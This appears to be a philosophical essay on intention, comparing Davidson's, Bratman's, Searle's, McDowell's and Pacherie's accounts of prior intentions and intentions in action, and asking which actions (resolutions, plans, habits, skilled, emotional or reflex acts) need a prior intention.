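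A defender of the belief theory can reply that the writer only intends to try to make ten copies, or that his intention includes unspoken conditions. The British philosopher Paul Grice supported the second reply with the example of a man who says that he intends to go to a concert on Tuesday, then adds that he may be in prison by then. Grice thought the man should have said that he intended to go if he was not in prison. Davidson answered that the man had spoken misleadingly but correctly. If an intention had to include every circumstance that might stop us, the list would never end, and "I intend to go if nothing prevents me" conveys almost nothing. Real conditional intentions depend on the agent's reasons, as when someone who dislikes loud music intends to leave a party early if the music is too loud.

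Davidson thought a different argument was stronger. A sailor sees a squall coming and intends to reef the mainsail, because otherwise the boat may capsize. The squall and the danger are reasons *to reef the sail*, but they are evidence *that he will reef it* only if we add facts about him, such as that he has noticed the squall and does not want to capsize. Intentions and beliefs about the future therefore rest on different reasons. Speaks (2009), in *Davidson on pure intending*, adds a simpler argument that Davidson did not give. An unwilling addict may believe that he will take the drug without intending to.

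The argument about reasons seems more convincing to me than the carbon-copy example, because it still works if we insist that the writer only intends to try.

### The all-out judgement

Davidson proposed that an intention is a kind of value judgement. Wanting something sweet corresponds to judging that an action is desirable *in so far as* it is the eating of something sweet, which he called a *prima facie* judgement. Without this qualification, someone who judged that eating anything sweet was desirable and that eating anything poisonous was undesirable would contradict himself about a poisoned sweet. To act, a person has to go beyond these partial judgements to an *all-out* judgement, an unqualified judgement that the action is desirable.

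Davidson had developed the distinction in an earlier paper on weakness of will. Luca Ferrero sets out the steps in the chapter *Intention* from *A Companion to Davidson*. The agent first weighs the prima facie judgements and reaches a verdict about what is best, all things considered. That verdict still depends on the considerations the agent has taken into account. A rational agent then drops that qualification and judges all-out in favour of the same action. A weak-willed person might conclude that going to bed would be best, all things considered, but judge all-out in favour of watching another film. She watches the film intentionally, against her better judgement.

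An intention for the future raises a difficulty, because no particular action exists yet for the agent to judge. Davidson replied that the judgement covers any action of the relevant sort, given what the agent believes about the future. If I intend to eat something sweet this afternoon, I have not approved of eating a poisoned sweet, since I do not expect any to be poisoned. My beliefs about the afternoon are the background to my intention, not conditions included in it. Davidson compared a present intention to an interim report, which may change with new information.

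A pure intention is an all-out judgement in favour of some future action of one's own, made in the light of one's beliefs. Like wanting, it is a pro attitude, but it is unconditional.

One objection is that intentions need not involve any verdict about value. *What is the content of an intention in action?* (2010) argues that we properly express an intention in action by saying "I am doing such-and-such", not by saying whether we should be doing it. Ferrero raises a different problem. A person can intend to do something at a certain time, realise that the time has come, and still not move. For example, someone who means to get up at seven may see that it is seven and stay in bed. Davidson's account of weakness of will does not cover this case, because it places the failure before the all-out judgement, which this person has already made.

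### Bratman's objections

Michael Bratman made the most influential criticism in his 1985 paper *Davidson's Theory of Intention*, where he argued that the theory faces two serious difficulties.

The first concerns equal options. Suppose a woman can stop at either of two bakeries on her way home tomorrow, but not both, and thinks neither is better. She can easily decide on one and intend to go there. On Davidson's theory, she would need an all-out judgement in its favour. If that judgement is that this bakery is better than the other, she does not believe it. If it is only that stopping there would be as good as anything else she could do, she can make the same judgement about the other bakery, and the theory then implies that she intends to stop at both.

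Bratman's second difficulty is that rational intentions must fit together. If it is rational for the woman to intend to stop at a bakery and rational for her to intend to catch the early train, it should be rational for her to intend to do both. Philosophers call this requirement *agglomeration*. Value judgements do not have to meet it, since two actions can each be desirable even if the agent cannot do both.

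Bratman traced the difficulties to Davidson's neglect of planning. The woman who decides on Monday to phone her friend on Tuesday treats the question of whether to phone as settled and bases other decisions on the answer. She can turn down an invitation for Tuesday evening and look up the number. Ferrero agrees that Davidson said little about the role of intentions in planning. Davidson explained how an agent rules out incompatible actions while deliberating, but not how an intention, once adopted, shapes later deliberation. In "Intending" he wrote that an intention need not be anything like a commitment.

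*Weak Wills*, in the London Review of Books, notes that Davidson replied to his critics in the same volume. The natural defence of a judgement theory in the bakery case is that the woman comes to prefer a bakery in deciding on it. If she tosses a coin, the result may give her a slight reason to prefer one bakery, though it is not evidence that the bread there is better. If she just picks one without a coin, it is unclear what her new judgement could rest on.

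*Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan's Ass* (2021) replies on Davidson's behalf that Bratman does no better, because no theory of practical reasoning, even one that gives plans a role, tells an agent which of two equally good options to choose. The ass in the title starves between two equally good piles of hay. That may be so, but Bratman needs only to allow that the agent can intend to go to one bakery without judging it better. A theory that identifies intentions with judgements in favour of an action has trouble allowing that.

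The objection does not undermine the argument for pure intending. One can agree with Davidson that intending is a distinct state, present both before and during an action, but reject his claim that the state is a value judgement. Bratman's criticism points towards a view of this kind, in which intentions are parts of plans.

### Whether the intention must come first

Anscombe and Davidson agreed that a person can act intentionally without having intended to do so beforehand, but they disagreed about what makes the action intentional. Anscombe held that it is intentional because of how the agent understands it while doing it, and she denied that intention causes action. The early Davidson held that beliefs and desires the agent already has when the action begins make it intentional by causing it. Leiter Reports (2011) describes this as a contrast between direct and indirect action. On Anscombe's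 view, a person exercises a power to act directly, and the action itself extends beyond the body. On Davidson's, beliefs and desires cause bodily movements, which then cause further events.

The contrast is less sharp than this suggests. Hunter points out that in "Agency" Davidson required agents to know what they are doing under some description. Hunter therefore finds two beliefs in Davidson's account. One is a general belief that helps to cause the action. The other is about that particular action, and the agent can have it only once the action is under way. This second belief is close to Anscombe's practical knowledge.

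By 1978 Anscombe and Davidson disagreed mainly about intention for the future. Anscombe thought it needed no theory of its own once we understood intentional action. Davidson had come to think that it was a separate state and that we could not understand intentional action without it. But he still did not require this state to come before the action. For a brief action such as a wave, he thought the all-out judgement might be the action itself, as Aristotle had suggested about the conclusions of practical reasoning. In that case the judgement cannot also cause the wave, which leaves only the desire and belief of the 1963 theory as prior causes.

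## How a prior intention is related to the intention in action

Searle held that every intentional action, even one as brief as the wave, contains an intention that makes the body move. He set out this theory in a 1979 paper and at length in his book *Intentionality* (1983). The theory raised a new problem. When someone acts on a prior intention, that intention must be closely connected to the intention in action, and the theory has to explain the connection. *McDowell on action and intention #1* (2017) quotes a passage in which Searle acknowledged this problem.

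### Searle's two intentions

Searle held that beliefs, desires and intentions all have *conditions of satisfaction*, which are what must be the case for a belief to be true, a desire to be fulfilled or an intention to be carried out. Someone who intends to skip breakfast, but skips it only because they forget about it, has not carried out their intention. This example counts against the natural suggestion that I carry out an intention if and only if I perform the action it represents, which is where *Intention and action* (2012), the chapter of his book on this subject, starts.

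Searle therefore put a causal requirement into the content of the intention. My intention to raise my arm is an intention that I raise it *because of this very intention*. He called this feature *causal self-reference*, and the American philosopher Gilbert Harman had proposed a similar idea. It is harder to say whether the requirement also rules out deviant cases, such as Davidson's unnerved climber.

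Both kinds of intention refer to their own causal role, but the rest of their content differs. As Pacherie sets out Searle's formulas, for raising an arm they come to this:

- Intention in action: my arm goes up as a result of this intention in action.
- Prior intention: as a result of this prior intention, an intention in action that presents my arm as going up causes my arm to go up.

The object of the intention in action is only the movement of the arm. The object of the prior intention is the whole action, which for Searle consists of the intention in action and the movement it causes. The order of causes is therefore as follows, with brackets around the action:

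prior intention → [intention in action → bodily movement]

The prior intention causes the action, while the intention in action is part of the action. *The Basic Structure of Intentionality, Action & Meaning*, a set of course notes on Searle's later book *Rationality in Action*, extends this chain back to the beliefs and desires from which a person deliberates. According to the notes, Searle thought the closest ordinary word for an intention in action was "trying". He also thought there were gaps in the chain. Someone may deliberate without reaching a decision, decide to do something but not try, or start writing a book and give up.

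Searle modelled his account of intention on perception, with the direction of causation reversed. If I see that the cat is on the mat, my experience is satisfied only if the cat's being there causes it. With an intention, the causation runs from the mind to the world. He compared a prior intention to the memory of a flower and an intention in action to the sight of one, which is more direct. An intention in action is also more detailed than a prior intention, since I have to raise my arm at a particular speed and in a particular way, which I need not have settled beforehand.

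Several philosophers, McDowell among them, objected that causal self-reference makes the content of an intention too sophisticated. A toddler who reaches for a cup is surely not thinking about her own intentions and what they cause. Searle replied that his formulas are a theorist's description of what would satisfy the intention, and that the agent need not have the concepts in them. Pacherie accepts this distinction, but thinks the reply would be more convincing if Searle could explain how the agent's own representation of the movement comes to include a reference to causation.

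Adams and Mele (1987), in *The Role of Intention in Intentional Action*, noticed that Searle is inconsistent about the object of an intention in action. He sometimes says it is my raising my arm and sometimes my arm's going up, and he never settles which. On his own theory these are different things, because my raising my arm includes the intention in action. If my raising my arm were the object, the intention would be aimed at something that includes the intention itself.

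### Taking an action apart

Searle's best-known examples in support of intentions in action are actions on impulse. In one, a man suddenly starts pacing the room. In another, a man hits someone and, if asked whether he first formed the intention to do so, might answer that he just hit him. Searle (1986), in *Minds Brains and Science*, also gives the example of ordinary conversation, in which people seldom think about what they will say next before they say it.

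These examples show that people can act intentionally without a prior intention, but they do not show that some other intention was present. In his early work, Davidson would have explained the blow by a desire and a belief, without appealing to an intention. Searle needed separate evidence that an action has a mental component of its own, and he thought two medical cases provided it.

William James, the American psychologist, described a patient who had no feeling in one arm. While the patient couldn't see, someone held the arm still and told him to raise it. He thought he had raised it, and was surprised to find that it hadn't moved. Searle concluded that the patient had the intention without the movement. The Canadian neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield produced movement without an intention by stimulating his patients' motor cortex with an electrode, which made their limbs move. The patients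 typically said that he had done it and they had not.

The cases show that trying to move and moving can occur separately, but they are weaker evidence that an ordinary action consists of the two joined together. That James's patient tried and failed doesn't imply that someone who successfully raises an arm first produces the same inner event, which then produces the movement. The cases also don't explain how a prior intention leads to an intention in action. James's patient presumably intended to obey before he tried to, but nothing in the case separates that intention from the trying.

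### Three accounts of crossing the street

McDowell compared Searle's theory with two others, using the example of a pedestrian who intends to cross when the light turns green. On Searle's account, her prior intention begins to generate intentions in action when she sees the light change. The objects of these intentions in action are the movements her limbs have to make, and her crossing consists of these intentions together with the movements they cause.

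The philosopher Brian O'Shaughnessy objected that this leaves out the woman's intention, when she is halfway across, to go the rest of the way. That intention is about something she has yet to do, and its object is not a limb movement. Searle replied that she still has "the remains of the prior intention", which shrink as she nears the far kerb and keep generating intentions in action until she arrives.

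The reply works less well for the man who steps off the kerb on the spur of the moment. He too intends, at each point, to go the rest of the way, so McDowell infers that Searle must give him a shrinking intention as well. But it can't be the remains of a prior intention, because he never had one. Searle's theory seems to have no category for this intention, since it did not come before the action, as a prior intention would, and its object is not a bodily movement, as an intention in action requires.

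McDowell may be reading Searle too narrowly. In his lectures, Searle says that the intention in action determines what a person is doing. If I walk to Hyde Park, I also get closer to Patagonia, but I am trying to get to Hyde Park, because that is my intention in walking. An intention only to move my legs could not determine this. He also says that when someone pushes a car, the intention causes the body to move, the body moves the car, and the car's movement is also part of the action. Searle seems to have wanted intentions in action to cover more than bodily movements. His formula for raising an arm hides this, because in that example there is nothing to achieve beyond the movement itself.

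In O'Shaughnessy's own account, the woman has an overarching intention to cross the street, which lasts from one kerb to the other. At every moment it causes a further intention to cover the remaining distance. It also causes intentions to move her limbs as needed, such as an intention to put a foot down carefully where the road is uneven. These limb intentions differ from Searle's intentions in action because their object is her moving her foot, not just the foot's moving.

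O'Shaughnessy denied that any of these intentions is *in* the action. He thought that a bodily action is both entirely physical and entirely psychological, and he called its psychological aspect *willing*. Animals in general can will, but fewer of them have intentions. When there is an intention, it starts the willing and guides it from outside. The overarching intention need not have begun as an intention for the future, so the impulsive pedestrian can have one too. But since it has to start him walking, it presumably exists at least an instant before he moves.

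McDowell thinks that a single intention can be first a prior intention and then an intention in action. When the light turns green, the woman's prior intention *becomes* an intention in action and does not generate a new one. What she intends is still to cross the street. He compares this to knowledge. Someone who sees the light change can say "The light is turning green", but later she has to say "The light turned green a while ago" to express the same piece of knowledge. In the same way, the woman's intention takes on a new "shape" when the time to act comes, as long as she knows that it has come, has not forgotten or changed her mind, and nothing prevents her.

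The intention keeps changing as she walks, with less of the street ahead of her and more behind. Baking a cake has the same structure, except that the remaining steps vary more. Once the baker has beaten the eggs, for example, she has to fold in the flour. McDowell sees no need for O'Shaughnessy's series of smaller intentions, because anyone who intends to cross the whole street and knows how far she has got will intend to cross the rest.

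He treats limb movements similarly, as shapes that the intention to cross briefly takes. He adds that people who walk normally don't know what their hips and knees are doing at a given moment, so they don't move them intentionally under that description. At most, they are intentionally moving as walking requires. *McDowell on action and intention #1* points out that when the woman adjusts her step to a bump in the road, she does so intentionally, even though she doesn't stop to think about it.

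McDowell holds that the man who crosses on impulse has the same kind of intention as the woman, but that his began as an intention in action.

The American philosophers Robert Brandom and George Wilson held that intentions in action differ from prior intentions because they can be directed at a particular action. While the woman waits, there is no crossing for her intention to be about, but when she is in the middle of the road there seems to be one. McDowell disagrees, because a bus may knock her down halfway. She would then have been crossing the street, though no crossing ever took place. There is a particular crossing only once she has crossed, and by then she no longer has the intention. He does allow that her intention can be about her *walking*, since anyone who is walking has already walked.

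McDowell also takes over O'Shaughnessy's idea that action has two aspects, but applies it to intention. He holds that an intention in action is the acting itself, described in a way that brings out its psychological aspect, rather than an outside cause of the acting or one component of it. A prior intention is then a potential action whose time has not yet come, and McDowell compares the two to a caterpillar and the butterfly it becomes. This is close to Thompson's view that to intend something is already to be under way with it. But McDowell does not have to say that the woman on the kerb has begun to cross, because her prior intention is still only a potential action.

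McDowell recommends his account mainly as simpler and more natural than the others. But Searle introduced intentions in action to explain why an arm's going up is sometimes something a person does. If the intention is the acting itself, it can't explain this by causing the movement. McDowell doesn't count that as a loss, because he rejects the view that reason operates behind our movements and initiates them. His account is therefore less helpful than Searle's to someone who wants a causal answer to Wittgenstein's question about the arm.

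### Guidance by feedback

All three philosophers say that an intention lasts while the action is going on, but an intention might last without keeping the action on course. Adams and Mele start from the intention's role in keeping the action on course. They draw on cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. A thermostat, for example, compares the actual temperature with a set temperature and switches the heating on or off to reduce the difference. Engineers call this *negative feedback*.

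In Adams and Mele's control model, a proximal intention, which is an intention to do something now, plays the role of a thermostat's set temperature. The agent perceives how her movement is going and corrects it when it departs from what she intends. If the pedestrian stumbles, she feels it and changes her next step to keep going. This process is the same whether she planned to cross or decided to on the spot, because a proximal intention can grow out of an earlier distal one or arise without one.

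Adams and Mele point out that Searle's theory has no place for feedback, and they regard the omission as fatal. A movement that runs to its end without correction is *ballistic*, and critics have long objected that the agent cannot control such a movement. Searle did hold that the intention in action causes the movement throughout, and Pacherie credits it with guiding and monitoring the action. But a cause can operate throughout a movement without guiding it, as gravity does when it pulls a sledge down a hill. Searle's formula doesn't explain what happens if my arm starts to go up crookedly.

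The case of James's patient supports Adams and Mele here. He intended to raise his arm, but it stayed where it was. He could neither feel nor see the arm, and having the intention did not enable him to tell that it hadn't moved, so he wrongly believed it had. We would expect this mistake if the intention sets the goal and the agent learns the result through perception.

"Fatal" is probably too strong, because Searle left feedback out without denying that it exists, and he could add it. But adding it would count against the view that intentions in action concern only limb movements. When the woman stumbles, she changes the movements she was about to make in order to reach the other side. An intention to make the original movements could not guide that change. Correction on this scale requires an intention to cross the street, which O'Shaughnessy and McDowell attributed to her from the start.

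### Distal, proximal and motor intentions

People also correct their movements on a much smaller scale. The woman's foot adjusts to the camber of the road without her thinking about it. This suggests that control has more than one level, and Pacherie assigns an intention to each.

Pacherie starts from Searle's two intentions and argues that they differ in more than the amount of detail. My prior intention to raise my arm uses the concept of raising an arm, which covers slow and fast movements alike. The intention in action specifies the movement without using concepts. Pacherie compares this to looking at a range of mountains. I may believe that some are rounded and some are jagged, but the shapes I see are far more specific than those two words. On her view, describing the movement more and more precisely would not turn a prior intention into an intention in action, because the description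 would still use concepts. Her view also implies that young children and animals can have intentions in action even if they lack the concepts they would need to form prior intentions.

For evidence, Pacherie turned to the French neurophysiologist Marc Jeannerod, who argued that the brain prepares a movement using *motor representations*. These encode such things as the force required, and treat objects in terms of what one can do with them. The same shape might count as an elongated rectangle when someone is identifying it, and as something to grasp with thumb and forefinger when they are picking it up. In 1991 Melvyn Goodale and his colleagues reported on a patient with brain damage who could not recognise objects. When they told her to take hold of one, she reached to the right place and shaped her hand to fit it. People with damage to a different pathway recognise objects but reach for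 them and grasp them badly. Pacherie cautions that the systems for recognising objects and for acting on them are not completely separate. To pick out a red apple from among green ones, the system that controls the hand needs information about colour from the system that recognises objects.

Pacherie later divided intentions into three kinds, called future-directed, present-directed and motor intentions in *Sense of Control*, and distal, proximal and motor intentions in *Intentions* (Mylopoulos and Pacherie 2019). A *distal intention* represents the whole action, usually in general terms, as when the woman intends to cross once the light is green. A *proximal intention* fits the plan to her situation, as when she intends to cross now, behind this bus and ahead of that cyclist. *Motor intentions* specify the movements themselves. The impulsive pedestrian has proximal and motor intentions but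 no distal intention. Pacherie (2008) connects this scheme with a theory of motor control in which the brain predicts the results of a movement and compares them with what happens, so feedback can operate at more than one level.

Motor intentions may not really be intentions. Pacherie holds that whenever a motor representation guides an action, the person has an intention that represents the action in just as much detail. Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, argues that some of these would violate constraints that any intention ought to meet, and she proposes a narrower class of detailed intentions that meets them. McDowell's remark about hips and knees points to a similar problem. If people neither know nor care how their knees are moving, it is odd to say that they intend those movements, even if something in their brains specifies them exactly. Calling these states motor representations would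 avoid the difficulty and leave most of Pacherie's theory unchanged.

### One intention or several

On all these accounts, the impulsive pedestrian has an intention but no prior intention, so all of them allow that a person can act intentionally without planning to. They differ about the woman who waited for the light, though to some extent only about how many intentions to count. As she crosses, something about her changes with every step, even though something else stays the same throughout. McDowell describes the changes as shapes of one intention, while Pacherie describes them as further intentions.

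If the woman changes her mind in the middle of the road and turns back, she drops a single purpose and her movements change with it, which fits McDowell's description well. McDowell can also accept the evidence from the patients with brain damage, which may seem to favour Pacherie because it shows that recognising an object and controlling the hand can fail separately. The patient who couldn't recognise the object still intended to take hold of it, and she succeeded. Her case separates two ways of using visual information, not two intentions, and McDowell already treats the ability to move one's limbs as something that intentions presuppose.

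A better test is the man who intends to get up at seven, sees that it is seven and stays in bed. Searle can say that the man's prior intention has not produced an intention in action, which is one of the gaps he recognised. Pacherie can say that a distal intention has not led to a proximal one. McDowell holds that accepting an answer to the question of what to do *now* just is beginning to act. Since the man has not forgotten, knows what time it is and is free to get up, McDowell must say that he has changed his mind, and perhaps now intends to get up at ten past. That is sometimes true, but people in this position often insist that they still intend to get up and are failing to do it, and a theory with two intentions allows for this.

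The two accounts also differ on whether we could find an intention in action inside the agent. If Searle is right, it is a mental event that produces the movement, and someone could in principle locate and time it. McDowell identifies the woman's intention in action with her crossing of the street, so on his view it is not any of the events in her brain as she steps off the kerb.

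## Which actions need a prior intention

The woman who waited for the green light and the man who stepped off the kerb both crossed the street on purpose, but only the woman had a prior intention. Crossing a street therefore doesn't need a prior intention, although many people form one before they cross. An action needs a prior intention only if nobody could perform it without one, or if people could hardly ever do so in practice.

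### Resolutions, plans and premeditated killing

Some actions need a prior intention because of what the words describing them mean. Suppose a man resolves on New Year's Day to give up sugar, and in February he keeps his resolution by turning down a slice of cake. The woman next to him turns down the cake too, but she can't be keeping a resolution if she never made one. Similarly, nobody can carry out their own plan before forming it. Skin damage counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though a lamp might have done identical damage. In the same way, refusing cake counts as keeping a resolution only if the refusal comes from a resolution. Described only as "turning down cake", the man's action did not need a prior intention any more than the woman's did.

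According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Holton takes a resolution to be an intention to stand firm in another intention, which makes that other intention harder to reconsider. On this view, a man who keeps his resolution to give up sugar needs one prior intention to give it up and another not to give in when somebody offers him cake.

Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, points out that the law separates crimes planned in advance from crimes of passion, whose outcome the offender intended only in the moment, and from crimes of negligence, whose harm the offender did not intend. A premeditated killing needs a prior intention, but a killing in a sudden rage may be just as intentional without one. Legal premeditation is an imperfect guide to prior intention, since some courts have accepted that a few seconds'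 thought can be enough.

### What planning is for

Bratman gave two reasons why people don't leave every decision until the moment of acting, though in principle they could. Deliberation takes time, which may be short when that moment comes, and people have to coordinate with each other and with their own later selves.

Before take-off, for example, a pilot decides the speed above which she will continue the take-off even if an engine fails. If one does fail, she will have a second or two to act and no time to weigh the remaining runway against the power she has left. Without a prior intention she would probably act too late, although nothing in the meaning of "continuing the take-off" requires one.

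Coordination creates a need for prior intentions even when there is plenty of time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone finds Poughkeepsie and Daytona Beach equally attractive for a holiday but can go to only one. Until they settle on Daytona Beach, there is no point in booking a hotel there. Once they have, they can fill in the details later, one by one. The intention also has to be fairly stable, because a traveller who expects to change their mind has no more reason to book than one who hasn't decided. Bratman argues in *Two Faces of Intention* that ordinary desires and beliefs do not guide later conduct in this way. A person may want to go to Daytona Beach for years without booking anything.

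Bridewell notes that someone who intends to buy bread this afternoon can already plan on a sandwich for tomorrow's lunch. Other people can also rely on an intention if they know about it. Bridewell also describes the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer's *implementation intentions*, small plans in the form of a rule, such as "When I order dinner at the restaurant, I will skip dessert". A dieter may forget this plan all day, but opening the menu can bring it back to mind.

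Coordination needs planning when one part of a joint project has to be ready before another can begin, or when people have to commit themselves before they can see what the others are doing. Otherwise, people can coordinate without a prior intention, as when two strangers meet in a doorway and step to opposite sides.

The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum doubts that planning requires a special state of intending. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argues that the rational requirements on someone with a plan are the same as those on someone in the middle of a long action. He may be right about the requirements, but the traveller still has to settle on Daytona Beach before booking the hotel, which is enough for the holiday to need a prior intention in practice.

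### Impulses, idle acts and small acts

The man who waves back and the doodler both act on purpose without a prior intention. Some idle movements are less clearly intentional. A student in a lecture might drum her fingers on the desk and notice only when her neighbour complains. If she truthfully says she wasn't aware of it, then by Anscombe's test she was not drumming intentionally. O'Shaughnessy called some such movements, like idly moving one's tongue around one's mouth, *sub-intentional*. He thought we do these things, but not intentionally under any description. If he is right, they need neither a prior intention nor an intention in action.

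A small act within a larger one may need no prior intention of its own. Suppose a driver on her way to work changes from second gear to third. She may have intended since breakfast to drive to work, but, as Searle observed of a similar case, she formed no prior intention to change gear. Her earlier intention was about where to go and didn't cover the gear change, since she could have had the same intention and taken a car with an automatic gearbox. She changed gear because of the speed of the car and the sound of the engine.

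Kalis and Ometto (2019), in *An Anscombean Perspective on Habitual Action*, describe a cook who is chopping onions for a risotto and takes an extra one from the cupboard. She does not first have to think "I need another onion". As she reaches out, she knows that she is getting an onion for the risotto, and on the view they take from Anscombe, this knowledge is enough to make the reaching intentional.

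### Habits

Psychologists usually define a habit as a learned response that a familiar situation triggers directly, whatever the person's current goals. Kalis and Ometto describe a woman who runs every morning at nine. The day after injuring her knee, she still reaches for her running shoes when the clock shows nine. They also retell a story about Soviet soldiers who landed in Cuba on a secret mission and marched away in perfect formation.

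Carruthers (2025), in *Illusions of Intentionality*, argues that habits are not intentional even when they serve a person's goals. A man stumbles into the kitchen each morning, takes down the grinder, grinds the beans and makes coffee. If asked why he is grinding beans, he will say that he wanted coffee. Carruthers thinks this explanation is false, because the man had no goal of making coffee in mind, even unconsciously. He had that goal when he acquired the habit, but now being in the kitchen sets off the sequence. His explanation comes from the capacity we use to interpret other people's behaviour, which we apply just as readily to our own.

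Carruthers supports this with the case of someone who goes into the bathroom on a gloomy afternoon to fetch nail scissors, switches on the light and finds themselves brushing their teeth. The light set off the bedtime routine. Carruthers suggests that we discover we have been acting out of habit only through slips like this.

But the person in the bathroom is surprised to be brushing their teeth and stops, whereas the man in the kitchen will probably look for another bag of beans if he finds the first one empty. Carruthers can reply that the man adopts a goal only when the empty bag interrupts his habit. Yet the man can start looking without first working out what he was doing, which suggests that he was already making coffee on purpose. In Frankfurt's example, a driver coasting downhill is satisfied with the car's speed and direction and does nothing to change them, but the car is still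 under his guidance because he is ready to intervene. The man may be guiding his morning routine in the same way.

Kalis and Ometto reach a similar verdict with a different argument. They reject the assumption that people act for a reason only if they deliberated first or have the reason at the front of their minds. The runner knows that she is reaching for her shoes in order to go running. Even on the morning after her injury, they say, she is surprised that she is doing it with a bad knee, but not that she is reaching for her shoes. This isn't true of the person in the bathroom, so the tooth-brushing fails Anscombe's test.

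Kalis and Ometto also argue that causal theories cannot easily count habits as intentional. The philosopher Peter Railton says that reasons can cause a habitual act unconsciously, provided they do so in the right way. They object that causal theorists usually explain the right way in terms of deliberation or awareness, which habits lack. This objection seems too quick, because some causal theorists appeal instead to whether the movement is sensitive to changes in what needs doing, and the man's search for another bag of beans is.

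Habits do not need a prior intention on any of these views. A habitual action may still carry out a prior intention, since Bratman counted a general policy, such as exercising once a week, as an intention. If the runner has a policy of running every morning, she is carrying it out when she reaches for her shoes. But a habit can outlast the policy, as when someone who has moved drives to their old address.

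### Skilled responses

A professional tennis player has about half a second to return a first serve of 125 miles an hour. Carruthers says that what reaches the eye takes almost that long to become conscious. By then the player has chosen between forehand and backhand, and most of the stroke is over. A faster visual system, separate from the one that produces conscious experience, guides his racket. He would be wrong to say afterwards that he consciously saw the ball coming to his backhand and consciously decided to hit it across the court. Carruthers concludes that the stroke was not intentional.

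The argument works against the player's story about a conscious decision, but it does not show that he lacked an intention in action, which, as Searle understood it, need not be conscious. The argument also leaves out the different descriptions of the stroke. Before the serve the player intended to return it if he could, so "returning the serve" describes something he had a prior intention to do. But he had no prior intention to hit a backhand across the court, because he did not know where the ball would go, so that part of his stroke is like the gear change.

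Skilled players do misdescribe their own performance. Kalis and Ometto discuss evidence, cited by the philosopher Michael Brownstein, that people who catch accelerating objects report that the objects fell at a constant speed. They answer that the players are wrong about the physics but still know what they are doing, which is moving to a certain spot to make the catch. The tennis player may likewise be wrong about when he saw the ball and still be right that he was returning the serve.

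*The Shape of Agency* (Shepherd 2021) gives a positive reason to count skilled responses as intentional. It holds that a person has control over their behaviour if it matches their plans repeatedly and flexibly in suitable circumstances, and that they act intentionally when they exercise enough control in carrying out a good enough plan. A sushi chef who cuts each piece of fish correctly, though no two pieces are alike, is a clear example. Shepherd's "plans" need not be made in advance, so the chef need not have intended each cut before making it. Years of practice let her cut accurately without thinking, and it would be strange if becoming an expert meant that she no longer cut the fish on purpose.

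Part of the disagreement is about the word "intentional". Carruthers reserves it for actions that people select in light of their beliefs and desires, but still rejects, in *Which actions?*, the view that we are passive when we act from habit, skill or emotion. Carruthers grants that actions we take after reflection draw on more of our beliefs and values, and so reflect more of ourselves. But we also do many things spontaneously, without conscious reflection, and we are plainly active in doing them. Carruthers holds that skilled and emotional actions involve us just as much as these spontaneous ones.

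### Kicking the door

In *Arational Actions* (1991), the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse described actions that people perform simply because they are in the grip of an emotion. She argued that they are counterexamples to the standard theory, on which a desire and a belief explain every intentional action. Her examples, listed in Scarantino and Nielsen's *Voodoo dolls and angry lions* (2015), include rumpling someone's hair out of love, kicking a door in anger, gouging holes in the picture of a hated person and rolling around in a dead wife's clothes out of grief. Hursthouse held that such acts are usually intentional and would not have happened without the emotion. The agent wants to do them but does not believe they will achieve anything.

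Michael Smith defended the standard theory by replying that the widower does have a relevant belief: he wants to roll around in his wife's clothes and believes that he can do so by moving as he does. Smith admitted that this explanation is unsatisfying unless we add that the man is grieving. Peter Goldie suggested that the woman who gouges the picture wants to scratch out her rival's eyes, but civilised restraint turns this desire into a wish, which she acts out on the picture. Scarantino and Nielsen point out that she could imagine the scene and leave the picture alone, so the wish does not explain why she acts. Goldie conceded that his account does not fit someone who kicks a table in anger. Scarantino and Nielsen think that an emotion can cause an action directly, without a belief and desire in between. Some of these actions serve the emotion's goal, while others resemble the redirected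 behaviour of animals that cannot do what they are driven to do.

In *Expressive Actions*, Bennett (2016) argues that people do have a reason for many such acts, though it is not a further end. He and his brothers decided to carry their grandfather's coffin instead of leaving it to the undertaker's staff. One of their motives was that carrying it did justice to what he had meant to them. Bennett thinks that ruffling a child's hair can do justice to one's affection in a similar way. The coffin example also shows that people can plan an act that expresses emotion, since the brothers talked it over beforehand, although the angry man who kicks the door has usually planned nothing.

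All these writers agree that many emotional acts are intentional, and the acts do not need a prior intention, whoever is right about reasons. Actions in sudden fear are less clearly intentional. Hursthouse took running from a bull to be an ordinary case of acting on a desire and a belief. Carruthers describes a hiker who turns and runs when a bear appears, and argues that the sense of danger sets off the movement automatically, before the hiker could have any goal. This is plausible for the hiker's first turn, but much less so for the next hundred yards, when the hiker is dodging trees and looking for the car.

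### Reflexes, tics and the spider

When a doctor taps the tendon below a patient's knee, her leg kicks. She has no intention in action and needs no prior intention. If she came to have her reflexes tested, she did have a prior intention that her leg would kick, but she still doesn't kick it on purpose. Similarly, a man who is startled by a face in the window doesn't jump on purpose, even if he hired someone to startle him.

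A movement is not intentional just because the person could have stopped it. Bennett notes that people can often suppress a smile even though smiling is often involuntary, whereas blushing and sweating seem to be entirely beyond their control. Similarly, many people with Tourette syndrome can hold a tic back for a while, but this does not make the tic intentional when it comes. At most, a person sometimes intentionally stops resisting it.

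A spider walking across a table is doing more than a leg that kicks. Frankfurt thought that spiders can be active or passive with respect to their own movements, just as people can. *Frankfurt’s Argument from Spiders* sets out his reasoning in steps:

1. In a spider's life there is a contrast between actions and mere happenings.
2. The contrast in a human life is the same one.
3. Spiders neither have intentions nor deliberate.
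4. So intention cannot explain the contrast in spiders.
5. So intention cannot explain the contrast in people either.

Some evidence from biology counts against the third step. The jumping spider *Portia labiata* hunts another spider that spits sticky gum from its fangs, and it takes detours that let it avoid approaching from the front. Philosophers tend to think that intentions require concepts, which spiders lack, but Pacherie's intentions in action do not, so on her view the third step may be false.

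If spiders do lack intentions, the argument shows that intention cannot explain the broad contrast between guided movements and mere happenings, but intention may still explain the narrower class of things people do intentionally. Frankfurt himself recognised this narrower class, and an older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise places the spider's goal-directed activity between involuntary behaviour and intentional action. So the spider needs no prior intention and may not need an intention in action.

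### A long task begun on impulse

A man starts digging a pond on a whim one Saturday. He stops at dusk with the hole half dug, intending to finish the next day. When he digs on Sunday, he is carrying out a prior intention, formed on Saturday, even though he began the pond without one.

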